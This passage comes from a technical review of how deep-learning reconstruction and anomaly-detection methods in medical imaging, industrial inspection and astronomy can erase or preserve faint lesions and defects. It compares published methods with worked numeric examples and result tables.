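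The test also favoured the method. The observer used to measure the gain and a second one that the researchers tried both had human-like channels, as the loss did. Both evaluated only the known location, so they couldn't detect false defects elsewhere. The researchers had also excluded patients whose healthy hearts appeared to have defects, and such apparent defects are a common source of false alarms for doctors.

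### Four human readers

A test with people avoids some of this circularity. *SPASHT* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of loss to scans that record only 10 of the usual 30 camera angles, which saves time but leaves gaps in the data. Four trained readers, none of them physicians, looked for defects in 60 cases, half of which had one.

| Reader | AUROC, 10 angles | AUROC, 10 angles with SPASHT | AUROC, all 30 angles |
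|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.78 |

On the unprocessed short scans, the readers did little better than guessing, with an average of 0.55. SPASHT raised their average to 0.68, a little over half the way to the full scan's 0.78. Each figure has a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.07, but all four readers improved. SPASHT can't have added information about the patient, so it must have made evidence in the short scan easier for people to use.

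The readers didn't see images from an ordinary denoiser, so their results don't show how much the detection term contributed. Yang and colleagues compared SPASHT with an ordinary denoiser only by using a model observer. In separate analyses of men and women, the ordinary denoiser did not improve detection and sometimes made it worse, though its RMSE and SSIM were close to SPASHT's.

### Defects the network has not seen

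A detection term might protect only the kinds of defect in the training set. This is a serious objection because the rare findings that matter most may be ones nobody thought to include. DEMIST and SPASHT were both trained on defects that covered 30 or 60 degrees of the heart wall, in two locations. DEMIST also improved detection of defects covering 45 degrees, but that size lies between the two training sizes.

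A harder test of SPASHT used 90-degree defects, which were outside its training range. Detection improved with 5 and 15 angles but not with 10. If the simulations are a guide, though, larger defects should be easier to preserve, so a more demanding test would use smaller ones or put them in other parts of the wall.

The form of the detection term probably matters too. A detector trained to recognize nodules rewards the denoiser only for keeping what looks like a nodule. DEMIST's term compares the denoised image with the real normal-dose image, so it penalizes any change in the channel values around the chosen location, whatever the cause. The term should therefore depend less on the defect's exact appearance, but no less on its location.

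In the lung experiment, when Li and colleagues trained with nodules in a fixed position and tested with nodules in random ones, much of the gain in detection disappeared. The gain shrank far less when they trained on random positions and tested on a fixed one. Developers can therefore reduce the problem by training on more varied abnormalities than they expect to encounter, but these tests changed only the nodule's position and did not include an unfamiliar disease.

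## Detectors that erase defects on purpose

Erasing a defect from a heart scan is a failure, but the same behaviour can help inspectors find defects. Engineers train a model only on healthy scans or images of flawless parts, have it rebuild a new image, and subtract the result from the original. If the model has replaced a defect with normal material, the defect appears in the difference. This method, a form of unsupervised anomaly detection, needs no examples of defects, so in principle it can find kinds that nobody has catalogued. Comparing the rebuilt image with the original also shows what a prior learned from normal images removes.

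### Subtracting a flawless copy

Suppose a camera records six neighbouring pixels on a metal part, with the made-up values below. Flawless metal has a brightness of about 100. A dent darkens the third and fourth pixels, and the sixth lies on a bright but harmless polishing mark. The system flags any pixel that changes by more than 15.

| | Pixel values | Change from the input | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
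| Input | 100, 102, 70, 72, 99, 120 | | |
| Ideal rebuild | 100, 101, 100, 101, 100, 119 | 0, 1, 30, 29, 1, 1 | the dent |
| Rebuild that copies the dent | 100, 102, 73, 74, 99, 120 | 0, 0, 3, 2, 0, 0 | nothing |
| Rebuild that also removes the mark | 100, 101, 100, 101, 100, 100 | 0, 1, 30, 29, 1, 20 | the dent and the mark |

The system misses the dent if the model copies it, and raises a false alarm if the model rewrites normal detail. *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging* (2025), a review, describes a trade-off in which forcing a model to change more of the image can alter healthy tissue, while making it more faithful to the image can preserve signs of disease.

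A detector can miss a defect that its model only partly erases. A model that halves every departure from normal, as in the earlier shrinkage example, would change the dent's darkest pixel by only 15 units, which is too little to raise an alarm. The same amount of erasure could still spoil a diagnostic image.

### How tightly an autoencoder compresses

An autoencoder compresses an image into a list of numbers and rebuilds the image from that list. If it has trained only on healthy brains, the list should leave out any tumour. In *Autoencoders for Unsupervised Anomaly Segmentation in Brain MR Images*, Baur, Denner and colleagues (2020) tested this by training autoencoders on scans of 110 healthy people. One autoencoder compressed each 16,384-pixel brain slice to 128 numbers, and another compressed it to 8,192.

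The looser autoencoder reproduced the lesions along with everything else. Its best possible Dice score for multiple sclerosis (MS) lesions was 0.23, compared with 0.39 for the tighter one. These scores are upper limits because the researchers used the correct answers to choose the alarm threshold. For tumours, both autoencoders scored about 0.30.

A variational autoencoder, which also discourages unusual codes during training, scored higher, at 0.47 for MS lesions and 0.44 for tumours, though its images were blurrier. Across the methods, detection depended more on the gap between the errors in lesions and in healthy tissue than on the accuracy of the whole image. On the tumour scans, methods that rebuilt healthy tissue less accurately tended to be better at detecting tumours. A developer who picks the autoencoder with the lowest overall error may therefore pick one that reproduces lesions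 in its output.

### Adversarial models and other people's anatomy

A generative adversarial network trained on healthy images can produce only images that resemble them, so it is less likely to copy a defect. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks to Guide Marker Discovery* (Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues, 2017) introduced AnoGAN, which searches for the generated image that best matches each new image. The search takes several hundred steps, so the same group's f-AnoGAN replaces it with an encoder that finds a match in a single pass. The encoder is trained after the generator. *Anomaly detection and automatic labeling for solar cell quality inspection* (2021) adapted f-AnoGAN to a factory task.

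The closest healthy image may show somewhat different anatomy from the patient's. In Baur and colleagues' tests, f-AnoGAN's error inside MS lesions was 2.6 times that of the tighter autoencoder, but its error in healthy tissue was almost four times as large. f-AnoGAN still detected lesions better, with a best possible Dice score of 0.49. A related model produced the sharpest brain images, but they often didn't match the patient's anatomy.

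Chen, You and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Lesion Detection via Image Restoration with a Normative Prior*, explain one cause of such false alarms. A lesion can affect the code for the whole image, so healthy regions change too. Their method instead starts from the original image Y and gradually alters it to find the image X that maximizes

ELBO(X) − λ · ‖X − Y‖.

ELBO(X) is high if X looks like a healthy brain, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for changing the original. The penalty adds up the brightness steps between neighbouring pixels in the difference X − Y, so it depends on the outline of a change rather than its area. Removing a square lesion 20 pixels wide and 30 units too bright adds a penalty of 80 × 30 = 2,400, or 6 per pixel. Removing an equally bright one 2 pixels wide adds only 8 × 30 = 240, but that is 60 per pixel. The penalty therefore suppresses scattered false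 alarms but also makes small lesions more likely to be left in place.

Chen and colleagues report an AUROC 0.13 higher than earlier unsupervised methods achieved, for both tumours and strokes. In the comparison by Baur and colleagues, closely related restoration methods had the highest Dice scores with the best possible threshold, 0.50 for MS lesions and 0.54 for tumours, but took minutes per scan. When the threshold was fixed in advance on other patients, no method averaged more than 0.42 for MS lesions or 0.44 for tumours. On MS scans from another hospital, the highest average was 0.21.

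### How much noise a diffusion model adds

A diffusion model doesn't have to compress the image. It adds noise to hide the defect and then removes the noise, filling in what the noise has hidden with healthy tissue. After t steps of adding noise, the original image x₀ has become

x_t = √ᾱ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε,

where ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and ᾱ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t increases. Wyatt, Leach and colleagues, in *AnoDDPM*, stopped after 250 of 1,000 steps. On their noise schedule, the image then has 72% of its original strength and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.69. By step 750, only 6% of the image's strength is left, and the model returned a completely different brain.

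The spatial scale of the noise also matters. Suppose a tumour differs from its surroundings by 0.3. At step 250 this difference has shrunk to 0.22. If the noise is independent in every pixel, averaging over a lesion of 2 by 2 pixels reduces the noise to a standard deviation of 0.35, which still hides the lesion. Averaging over a tumour of 40 by 40 pixels reduces it to 0.017, so the tumour stands out by more than 12 standard deviations. The noisy image then retains enough information for the network to reproduce the tumour.

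Wyatt and colleagues saw this problem with Gaussian noise, which left large tumours in place. They replaced it with simplex noise, made of smooth blotches of several sizes. On scans of 22 patients with tumours, the AUROC for individual pixels was 0.60 with Gaussian noise, 0.79 with f-AnoGAN and 0.86 with simplex noise. They chose 250 steps because it worked best on these same patients, which favours their method. The best number of steps also differed greatly between two large tumours. They also tried the method on leather from MVTec AD, a collection of images for testing industrial inspection, but showed only example pictures.

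*Binary Noise for Binary Tasks* (2024) describes a "noise paradox" in which more noise removes more of the anomaly but is also more likely to alter healthy tissue. The noise that works best for detection may also produce worse images. In *Diffusion Models for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Fetal Brain Ultrasound* (2024), simplex noise gave the best detection, with an AUROC of 0.71, but reconstructed healthy scans much less accurately than Gaussian noise. *A Survey of Emerging Applications of Diffusion Probabilistic Models in MRI* (2023) describes a comparison in which coarse noise worked better than both simplex and Gaussian noise. A simple denoising autoencoder also detected more than the diffusion models, though the diffusion models produced more convincing healthy images.

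### Which brain lesions the detectors find

*Evaluating normative representation learning in generative AI for robust anomaly detection* (Bercea, Wiestler and colleagues, 2025) compared these families on 171 varied brain abnormalities and on a separate set of strokes. The Dice scores are again the best achievable.

| Method | Abnormalities found, out of 171 | Dice, small strokes | Dice, large strokes |
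|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 25 | 0.004 | 0.13 |
| f-AnoGAN | 99 | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| AnoDDPM, Gaussian noise | 114 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| AnoDDPM, simplex noise | 133 | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| PHANES | 157 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| AutoDDPM | 159 | 0.09 | 0.38 |

The autoencoder found so few because it mostly copied its input. PHANES and AutoDDPM first locate suspicious regions and then rewrite mainly those, which leaves the rest of the brain image largely unchanged. An abnormality counted as found even if the detector flagged only 10% of the pixels in the box experts had drawn around it. On a stricter score that also penalizes false alarms, AutoDDPM reached 42%. A one-pixel error along the edge also lowers the Dice score more for small strokes, because it affects a larger share of their area.

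Sixteen radiologists also rated rebuilt images mixed with real healthy scans, and AutoDDPM's images often passed as real. A model built to erase disease from scans can therefore produce images that look authentic to a doctor who doesn't have the originals.

More recent methods still often miss small lesions. In *MIRTO*, Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee (2026) tested three methods on 312 patients with brain tumours. The methods, which compare a scan with a healthy version of it, found 91.5–99.7% of large lesions but only 3.6–7.3% of small ones. "Small" meant less than about 17 cm³, the volume of a ball 3.2 cm across, so many of these lesions were not tiny.

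Cleaning up the resulting maps can erase even more lesions. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee prove that deleting a flagged region raises the Dice score whenever the share of true lesion in that region is less than half the current score. If Dice is 0.5, deleting a region that is 20% lesion raises the score, even if the region contains the only sign of a small tumour. For one diffusion method, a clean-up step raised Dice by 0.085 at an equal volume of false alarms but lowered the share of lesions found from 67% to 63%. For another method, the share of small lesions found fell to zero.

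More healthy training data doesn't solve the problem. In *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025) trained six methods on almost 3,000 healthy scans. Dice scores ranged from about 0.03 to 0.65, depending on the method and disease. Most of the methods they retrained on only 92 scans performed almost as well.

### Comparing features and simulating damage

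Subtracting pixels also works poorly on factory surfaces when the model shifts the texture slightly. Suppose the grain of brushed metal has the values 90, 110, 90, 110, and a model rebuilds it one pixel to the side, as 110, 90, 110, 90. Every pixel differs by 20, though the texture is the same. Mousakhan, Brox and Tayyub (2023), in *Anomaly Detection with Conditioned Denoising Diffusion Models*, write that traditional methods that rebuild the image had struggled to compete. Their method uses the input image to guide the rebuilding, so that normal patterns stay in place.

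Other systems compare features, which are numbers that describe a whole patch. With two features, average brightness and typical deviation from it, both versions of the grain are (100, 10). A dent that darkens the grain to 60, 80, 60, 80 gives (70, 10) and stands out. Real systems use many more features, taken from a network usually trained on everyday photographs. PatchCore stores the features of flawless patches and flags a new patch if even its nearest match is too different. Dinomaly trains a network to rebuild normal features and flags those it rebuilds badly. The network could still copy a defect, but small shifts in the pixels should matter less.

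DRAEM trains on simulated defects. A program adds artificial damage to images of flawless parts. Because the original image and the damaged area are both known, the network can learn to remove the damage and mark where it was. The realism of the damage matters. *AnomalyDiffusion* (2023) generated defects from a small number of real examples. A detector trained on these generated defects located real ones better than the same detector trained on DRAEM's simulated defects, but the method requires some real defects.

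Training on simulated damage also works well for brain scans. Disyre, which learns to undo artificial anomalies, had the best overall results in the benchmark by Frotscher and colleagues. The feature-based methods, including PatchCore, were generally less affected by unfamiliar scanners but struggled with small lesions. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee tested AnomalyDINO, which compares features much as PatchCore does. It found only 21% of lesions, while the three methods that compare a scan with a healthy version of it found 61–67%. One likely reason is that AnomalyDINO's patches are 14 pixels wide, so a lesion covering four pixels changes a patch's average brightness by only 2% of the lesion's contrast. Features learned from photographs may also describe brain tissue poorly.

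### Erased without an alarm

A detector can miss a lesion even when the model has erased it. If a defect is only 5 units darker than the metal around it, erasing it fully changes the image by 5 units, which is below the threshold of 15 in the first example. The low detection rates for small and faint lesions therefore don't mean that these lesions survive in the rebuilt image.

The results of Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee suggest that many missed lesions are at least partly erased. Of the 472 lesions they counted, each of the three methods missed 123 to 137 that had scored above the median for the patient's healthy tissue, and only 9 to 17 that had not. Half of the healthy tissue also scores above the median, so this evidence is only suggestive.

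The size of the lesions a model removes depends on how it discards information. Fine-grained noise hides small lesions and leaves large ones, which matches the greater loss of small signals in the simulated SPECT images. Coarser noise can remove large tumours too. Networks with more parameters may preserve large tumours; Baur and colleagues found that larger autoencoders reconstructed them more accurately.

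The evidence on contrast is less consistent. Frotscher and colleagues found that detectors missed faint lesions more often. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee found that size mattered much more than contrast, which had a clear additional effect in only one of the three methods that compare a scan with a healthy version of it. Low contrast makes erasure harder to notice, but neither study shows that it makes a model erase more.

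A prior learned only from normal images also removes healthy detail that varies from person to person. Wyatt and colleagues had trouble separating tumours from nearby brain folds, and Baur and colleagues discarded differences along the brain's edge because they caused false alarms. In the benchmark by Frotscher and colleagues, false alarms in healthy people increased with age, probably because the methods treated normal ageing as disease. An image-cleaning program with a similar prior could make an older brain look younger.

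Including disease in the training data hurts a detector that works by erasing lesions but helps a program that is supposed to preserve them. According to *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging*, diseased data can significantly weaken a detector even when it makes up only 3% of the training set. This is mildly encouraging for programs meant to preserve lesions, because it suggests that a small share of examples can change what counts as normal under the prior.

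All of these detectors need a complete original to subtract from, which a fast MRI scan doesn't provide. Selective anchoring and a method called KLIP apply detection to incomplete measurements.

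## Reconstruction methods designed to keep lesions

In fast MRI scans and CT scans with few X-ray views, the reconstruction program has to preserve lesions. Researchers have tried training networks on the small features that networks tend to lose, generating several images from the same measurements, and preventing the network from changing what the scanner measured well. These methods can preserve a lesion only to the extent that the measurements contain evidence of it.

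### Training on the features a network loses

In 2020, Kaiyang Cheng and colleagues proposed searching for small features that a reconstruction network fails to reproduce and adding them to its training. This is a form of adversarial training, in which a program looks for inputs that make a network fail and the network then learns from them. Calivá, Cheng and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robust Training of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models*, tested whether the method also helps with real lesions. Their training works as follows:

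1. A program adds a small, randomly shaped feature to a complete knee scan and deletes the data that a fast scan would skip.
2. The network reconstructs the image.
3. The program tries other shapes and positions and keeps the feature that the network reconstructs worst.
4. The network trains on the image with that feature, with an extra penalty for errors in and around it.

The penalty is an example of a lesion-weighted loss:

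L = α · L_image + β · L_feature.

L_image is the usual loss over the whole image. L_feature adds up the squared errors in the feature and the five pixels around its border, then divides by the sum of the squared true values over the same pixels. The researchers set α to 1 and β to 10.

Suppose a feature of 10 pixels has a brightness of 0.8, the 140 pixels around it have a brightness of 0.2, and the network paints over the feature with 0.2. In an image of 100,000 pixels, this adds only 10 × 0.6 / 100,000 = 0.00006 to the average absolute error. But

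L_feature = (10 × 0.6²) / (10 × 0.8² + 140 × 0.2²) = 3.6 / 12 = 0.3,

which adds 3 to the loss after weighting. The same error in ten background pixels elsewhere would still cost only 0.00006. Like any squared error, though, the term ignores whether the feature is too bright or too faint.

Calivá and colleagues tested a U-Net and I-RIM, the network that won the single-coil category of the fastMRI knee competition. They tried eleven random features on each test image and counted the hardest one as lost if its L_feature was above 0.25. They also measured the error inside boxes that a radiologist had drawn around real lesions. In another experiment, they gave the extra training weight to these real lesions instead of to planted features.

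| Network and training | Planted features lost, fourfold | Planted features lost, eightfold | Error in real lesions, fourfold | Error in real lesions, eightfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, ordinary | 88.9% | 93.0% | 0.052 | 0.092 |
| U-Net, planted features | 3.4% | 13.4% | 0.053 | 0.091 |
| U-Net, real lesions | 88.1% | 93.0% | 0.054 | 0.089 |
| I-RIM, ordinary | 10.6% | 91.0% | 0.046 | 0.071 |
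| I-RIM, planted features | 0.01% | 2.9% | 0.046 | 0.071 |
| I-RIM, real lesions | 17.4% | 92.8% | 0.042 | 0.064 |

Training on planted features prevented most of the losses and barely reduced overall quality. The U-Net's SSIM at fourfold acceleration fell from 0.721 to 0.719. The retrained networks received the same kind of data as the originals, so the data must have contained evidence of most of the features that the original networks lost, which makes those losses anomaly erasure in the strict sense.

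The benefit hardly carried over to real bone and cartilage lesions. The error inside them barely changed, and a radiologist saw only slight improvements in the images. Weighting real lesions reduced I-RIM's error in them by about 9% at both speeds, but I-RIM became no better at keeping the planted ten-pixel specks.

Lower error did not reliably make lesions easier to detect either. At eightfold acceleration, weighting real lesions raised a lesion classifier's sensitivity on the U-Net's images from 60% to 68%, compared with 78% on complete scans. On I-RIM's images, it lowered sensitivity from 76% to 72%. Specificity changed in the opposite direction each time, and the AUROC changed by less than one point, so the weighting mostly changed how readily the classifier reported a lesion.

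### Correcting the image with the measurements

A correction after the network has finished can restore a lesion without any retraining. Huang, Preuhs and colleagues (2020), in *Data Consistent CT Reconstruction from Insufficient Data with Learned Prior Images*, developed one for CT scans with missing data:

1. A U-Net turns the flawed CT image into a clean one.
2. A program calculates from the clean image what the scanner would have recorded in the missing views.
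3. An iterative method computes a new image from the real and calculated views together. On noisy scans, it may depart ten times as far from the calculated views as from the real ones.

In one test, the researchers reduced the scanner's rotation from the usual 210 degrees to 150. The U-Net erased a lesion that was visible in a conventional reconstruction of the same data, and the correction restored it. In scans of patients who didn't fit in the scanner's field of view, the correction also removed two false lesions that the U-Net had added, one of them realistic enough to mislead a radiologist. The researchers selected these examples from 17 patients and gave no count of how many lesions the method saved or lost.

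The result depends on how closely the image has to match the measurements. Huang and colleagues found that noise remained in the image when they required too close a match, and that the method smoothed away fine structures when they allowed too loose a match.

### Holding reliable components fixed

Selective anchoring, the method of Tricard and colleagues, makes this choice separately for each component of an image. In MRI, the components are wave patterns that add up to the image. Each component that the scanner measures has a reliability ratio,

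r = variance among normal images / noise variance of the measurement,

which is the same r that determines shrinkage in the one-number model. If r is above a cutoff κ (kappa) of at least 1, the method sets the component to its measured value and the network can't change it. These components make up the held part of the image. The network fills in the rest, called the free part, which consists of the unreliable components and the null space.

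The earlier example had a tumour with a brightness of 130 in tissue that averages 100. Reducing the standard deviation of the noise from 5 to 5/3 raises r from 1 to 9, and the posterior mean then shows the tumour at 127 on average. Anchoring shows it at 130 on average but is slightly noisier, with a variance of 2.8 instead of the posterior's 2.5. In this model, the variance of a held component is 1 + 1/r times that of the posterior, so holding a component less than doubles the variance when r is above 1.

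The held part can be small. In a simulated MRI scan that samples 64 of 256 lines, the scanner measures 16,384 components of a 65,536-pixel image. A cutoff of 1 holds 4,833 of them, and a cutoff of 30 holds 757. The network still determines most of the image, but the scanner's evidence is strongest for the held components.

Tricard and colleagues prove that, over repeated scans of the same patient, the held part of a lesion is correct on average and a 90% interval around each held component contains the true value 90% of the time. Both results hold however rare the lesion is and whatever network fills in the free part, unlike the guarantee for ordinary posterior intervals. In the simulated MRI scans, the 90% intervals of eight existing generative methods contained the true value for 68% of the held components on average, and anchoring raised this to 90%.

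The guarantee doesn't cover the free part, or individual pixels, because each pixel mixes held and free components. It also requires an accurate model of the scanner and its noise. In a test on photoacoustic imaging, which computes images from sound waves that tissue emits when it absorbs light, errors in the model of the instrument were about ten times as large as the noise. Anchoring then made the lesions less accurate with all three methods tested. In CT, underestimating the noise by 20% raised the false alarm rate to 13–18%, against a target of 5%.

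### Better detection and noisier images

To look for tumours in the MRI scans, Tricard and colleagues rebuilt each image 16 times, subtracted an estimate of the healthy brain from the average, and divided the difference by its uncertainty. This score is unreliable if the 16 images agree too closely. For example, a harmless difference of 2 units with an uncertainty of 0.2 would score 10, while a tumour that differs by 10 units with an uncertainty of 2 would score 5. A threshold high enough to ignore the harmless difference would also miss the tumour.

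The test covered 60 patients, with tumours in 661 image slices and none in another 701. The researchers fixed the thresholds in advance on healthy slices from other patients. Anchoring raised the mean sensitivity of the eight methods from 20.2% to 44.1%, while the false alarm rate stayed almost the same (3.2% and 3.3%). When they instead set each threshold to allow 0.25 false marks per slice, anchoring raised the share of lesions found from 38.8% to 47.5%.

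Anchoring raised tumour contrast only slightly in this test, from 91.6% to 92.8% of its true value, so most of the gain in detection probably came from more realistic uncertainty. The results for individual methods fit this explanation. Before anchoring, DDNM's 90% intervals contained the truth for only 32% of the held components, and its sensitivity at the fixed threshold rose from 2.3% to 43.5%. EDM's intervals were already accurate, and its sensitivity rose by only 3.9 percentage points. Tricard and colleagues caution that no single mechanism explains all eight results. Contrast improved more in simulated CT scans with artificial lesions, where it rose from 61–62% to 78–79% of its true value for two of the methods.

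Small tumours remained hard to find. The table gives the share of lesions found at 0.25 false marks per slice:

| Tumour diameter | Without anchoring | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| 11–23 mm | 6.9% | 10.1% |
| 23–34 mm | 30.1% | 43.0% |
| 34–45 mm | 55.7% | 67.3% |
| 45 mm or more | 71.9% | 79.3% |

With anchoring, allowing one false mark per slice raised the figure for the smallest tumours to 29.2%. These tumours were all more than 1 cm across, so the results provide little evidence about lesions of a few millimetres.

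Anchoring also lowered average whole-image SSIM from 0.950 to 0.804, which would rank it near the bottom of a typical competition. The held components keep their measurement noise, and most of the drop comes from noise in the empty space around the head. Putting the same noisy components into the true images gave an SSIM of 0.990 inside the brain and 0.810 in the background. A developer who chose methods by whole-image SSIM would therefore reject this one mainly because of background noise.

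The healthy reference probably limits detection more than the reconstruction does. A program makes this reference by regenerating the image in alternating 16 mm squares, which can leave part of a tumour in place or change normal anatomy. When the reference was instead made from the true image and expert tumour outlines, AUROC was 100% even without anchoring. That test was unrealistically easy, because each healthy slice served as its own reference. In CT, distorting a perfect reference by only 2 mm caused false alarms in 75–84% of healthy slices.

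Adding tumours to the training data helps recover the part of a lesion that anchoring can't protect. When Tricard and colleagues trained some networks on a set in which 66% of the slices contained tumours, one method's recovery of the tumour signal in unmeasured components rose from 57% to 72%. With this training, anchoring improved the method's tumour contrast by only 1.4 percentage points instead of 2.7, so the benefits of anchoring and tumour training partly overlap. Hospitals can't collect examples of every rare disease, but anchoring's guarantee for the part of a lesion it does protect doesn't depend on such examples. All of these scans were simulated, and anchoring has yet to be tested on raw data from a scanner with several coils.

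### Measuring how far the data pull the model

KLIP looks for anomalies without a healthy reference. Kheirandish, Hong and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *KLIP*, compare the images that a diffusion model considers likely before it receives a patient's measurements with those it considers likely afterwards. If the measurements pull the model far from its usual output, the patient probably has some feature that was rare or absent in the training data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions, measures the size of this change. In the one-number model, with normal mean m, normal variance p, noise variance n and a reading of y, it is

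D = p(y − m)² / [2(p + n)²] + a constant.

With m = 100 and p = n = 25, a harmless reading of 105 adds 0.125 to the score and a tumour reading of 130 adds 4.5. The tumour reading is six times as far from normal but adds 36 times as much.

For whole images, KLIP estimates the divergence while the diffusion model forms the image. At each step, the model moves the image toward what is typical, and a correction moves it toward the measurements. KLIP squares these corrections, averages them over several runs and adds them up. A tumour that looks faint in the finished image can therefore still raise the score, because matching the measurements required large corrections there.

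Adding up the corrections over the whole image would hide those for a small tumour among those for healthy tissue. When Kheirandish and colleagues placed small artificial stars in CT scans, whole-image scores did not distinguish the altered scans from the originals. Scoring small blocks separately worked much better, and limiting the score to certain steps helped further.

With KLIP, a model trained only on healthy abdominal scans located realistic artificial liver tumours in simulated CT data from just 24 X-ray views. Another, trained on photographs of celebrities, flagged the implant around the eye of Seven of Nine, a *Star Trek* character, in a blurred picture. KLIP therefore flags whatever differs from the training images, and a doctor would still have to decide whether it is disease. It also can't flag a feature that lies entirely in the null space, because such a feature causes no corrections.

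Tricard and colleagues' own version of KLIP reached an AUROC of 83.7% in the MRI test. Anchoring raised this to 93.7%, and raised sensitivity at a 5% false alarm rate from 55.1% to 71.2%. These were the best results of any practical method in that test. They chose the block size and other settings using patients with labelled tumours, so the figures may be too optimistic for a disease that nobody has labelled. Still, the two techniques complement each other, because the detector picks up the pull of the measurements and anchoring keeps the prior from counteracting that pull where the evidence is strong.

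### Different images that fit the same scan

Sometimes the measurements can't settle whether a lesion is present. Morshuis, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Detail*, propose showing the doctor several possibilities. Because repeated sampling seldom shows the less likely ones, their method, Semantically Diverse Reconstructions (SDR), searches directly for images with different medical content:

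1. Start with a finished reconstruction and mark the regions where an abnormality might be. A detection network can propose them, or a doctor can draw a box.
2. Make copies of the image and add a little random noise to each.
3. Describe each marked region by a list of features from a detection network, and adjust the copies to make their features differ more from those of the other images.
4. Limit how far each copy can depart from the original image.
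5. Restore the measured frequencies to their recorded values, so that every copy fits the data.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5.

The choice of features matters because a slight change in overall brightness can alter many pixels without suggesting a different diagnosis. The researchers therefore trained a network to give features that stay stable under small changes to the image. With an ordinary detection network, SDR was no better than repeated sampling. SDR takes about three seconds per image, while some diffusion models need minutes for each sample.

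Morshuis and colleagues tested SDR on knee scans with the ten most common kinds of abnormality in their data set, starting from the output of three reconstruction methods. A separate detector searched three images of each knee. For all three methods, recall was higher with SDR than with three ordinary reconstructions, though the paper shows recall only in a chart, without percentages. Mean average precision, a detection score that also penalizes false alarms, stayed about the same or improved. In the version meant to use boxes drawn by people, a program instead shifted and resized the correct boxes, which gave that version an unrealistic advantage. The fully automatic version also improved recall, without this help.

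SDR's higher recall doesn't mean that it recovered lost evidence, because every version of the image fits the recorded data and a tear that appears in only one of them is merely possible. *Robustness and Inherent Ambiguity in Deep Learning-Based Accelerated MRI Reconstruction*, a thesis from the University of Tübingen, where most of the SDR researchers work, describes such alternatives as plausible but less probable. A doctor also can't tell from the set of images how probable the tear is. The set can show where more data would be useful, and Morshuis and colleagues suggest taking further measurements when the images differ.

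### Whether uncertainty maps reveal erasure

An uncertainty map marks the pixels that a reconstruction may have got wrong. Developers often make one by training several copies of a network (a deep ensemble) from different random starting points and measuring how much their outputs differ at each pixel. This method can miss an error that all the copies share. Suppose a tumour has a brightness of 130, but five networks trained on healthy brains reconstruct it as 99, 100, 100, 100 and 101. The standard deviation of these values is only 0.7, but their average error is 30. *Learning to Predict Error for MRI Reconstruction* (2020) points out that deep ensembles and two other standard methods do not estimate this kind of systematic error.

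Some evidence also supports the uncertainty maps. Thomas Küstner and colleagues were concerned that realistic-looking images could hide missing disease, so they applied deep ensembles to fastMRI scans in *Predictive uncertainty in deep learning-based MR image reconstruction using deep ensembles* (2024). Morshuis and colleagues report that the study found the highest uncertainty in regions containing disease.

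Uncertainty can be higher on average in diseased regions and still be low where a lesion has been erased. The networks' outputs may differ where they all partly preserve a lesion, which raises the average, but match where they have all replaced one with healthy tissue. Low uncertainty is therefore weak evidence that nothing is missing, although high uncertainty is still a reason to look more closely.

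The MRI test by Tricard and colleagues supports this caution. Without anchoring, the eight methods' 90% intervals contained the true pixel value inside tumours only 53–85% of the time, depending on the method. A version of anchoring that adds fresh measurement noise to each of the 16 images raised this coverage for seven of the eight methods, but the range across all eight was still only 59–84%. The methods kept most of the tumour's contrast but were too confident about the pixel values there, where a warning would matter.

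Pixel maps can also miss changes in shape. *Evaluating structural uncertainty in accelerated MRI* (2025) used ensembles to reconstruct fast scans and a program to outline anatomical structures in the results. The outlines varied within an ensemble, but variation in pixel brightness was a poor predictor of this. A structure's edge can move by a pixel or two, changing its measured volume, without much change in the brightness of most pixels.

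Calculating uncertainty with a Bayesian method may help. *Trustworthy MRI Reconstruction via Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification with Sparsity Prior Models* (2026) compared deep ensembles of two reconstruction networks with a Bayesian method that assumes only that an image can be described simply, with few large coefficients. The paper checked each uncertainty map against the actual errors and concluded that the Bayesian method can be more reliable. This method has no learned bias toward healthy brains, but it can still smooth away a faint lesion.

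Developers could use a planted-anomaly test like that of Calivá and colleagues to check whether each of these maps shows high uncertainty where the network removed a feature.

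## Faint and unusual objects in telescope images

Astronomers already run the planted-anomaly test routinely. They insert artificial stars into their images and count how many their software finds, which lets them estimate how many real objects they have missed. The test matters more now that networks clean and sharpen telescope images. These networks can make an image look better while removing most of a faint galaxy's measured light. Not every study of them counts the objects that disappear.

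### Blur and noise

A telescope on the ground looks through moving air, which spreads the light of each star into a small disc, and its optics add more blur. Astronomers call the shape of this disc the point spread function. If x is the true image and h the point spread function, the telescope records

y = h ∗ x + noise,

where ∗ means convolution, which replaces every point of light with a copy of h.

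Deconvolution tries to undo the blur in an image, which weakens the finest wave patterns most. If blur reduces a pattern to 1% of its strength, restoring the pattern multiplies its noise by 100, so in practice the finest patterns behave like a null space.

Noise can hide a faint object even without blur. Suppose 100 photons from a galaxy land on a patch of the detector that also receives 10,000 from the sky. The total varies by about 100, so the galaxy stands out by only 1 standard deviation. Adding up 16 exposures raises this to 4, because it grows with the square root of the total exposure time. Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, where a higher number means a fainter object and each step is a factor of about 2.5. According to *Deeper detection limits in astronomical imaging using self-supervised spatiotemporal denoising* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the James Webb Space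 Telescope (JWST) would need about four days to reach magnitude 31 in one filter and about a month to reach magnitude 32.

### Training without a clean sky

Nobody has a noise-free picture of the sky to train on, so some developers simulate galaxies and add blur and noise. Others take sharp images from the Hubble Space Telescope and degrade them until they resemble images from ground-based telescopes. Self-supervised methods train on noisy data alone.

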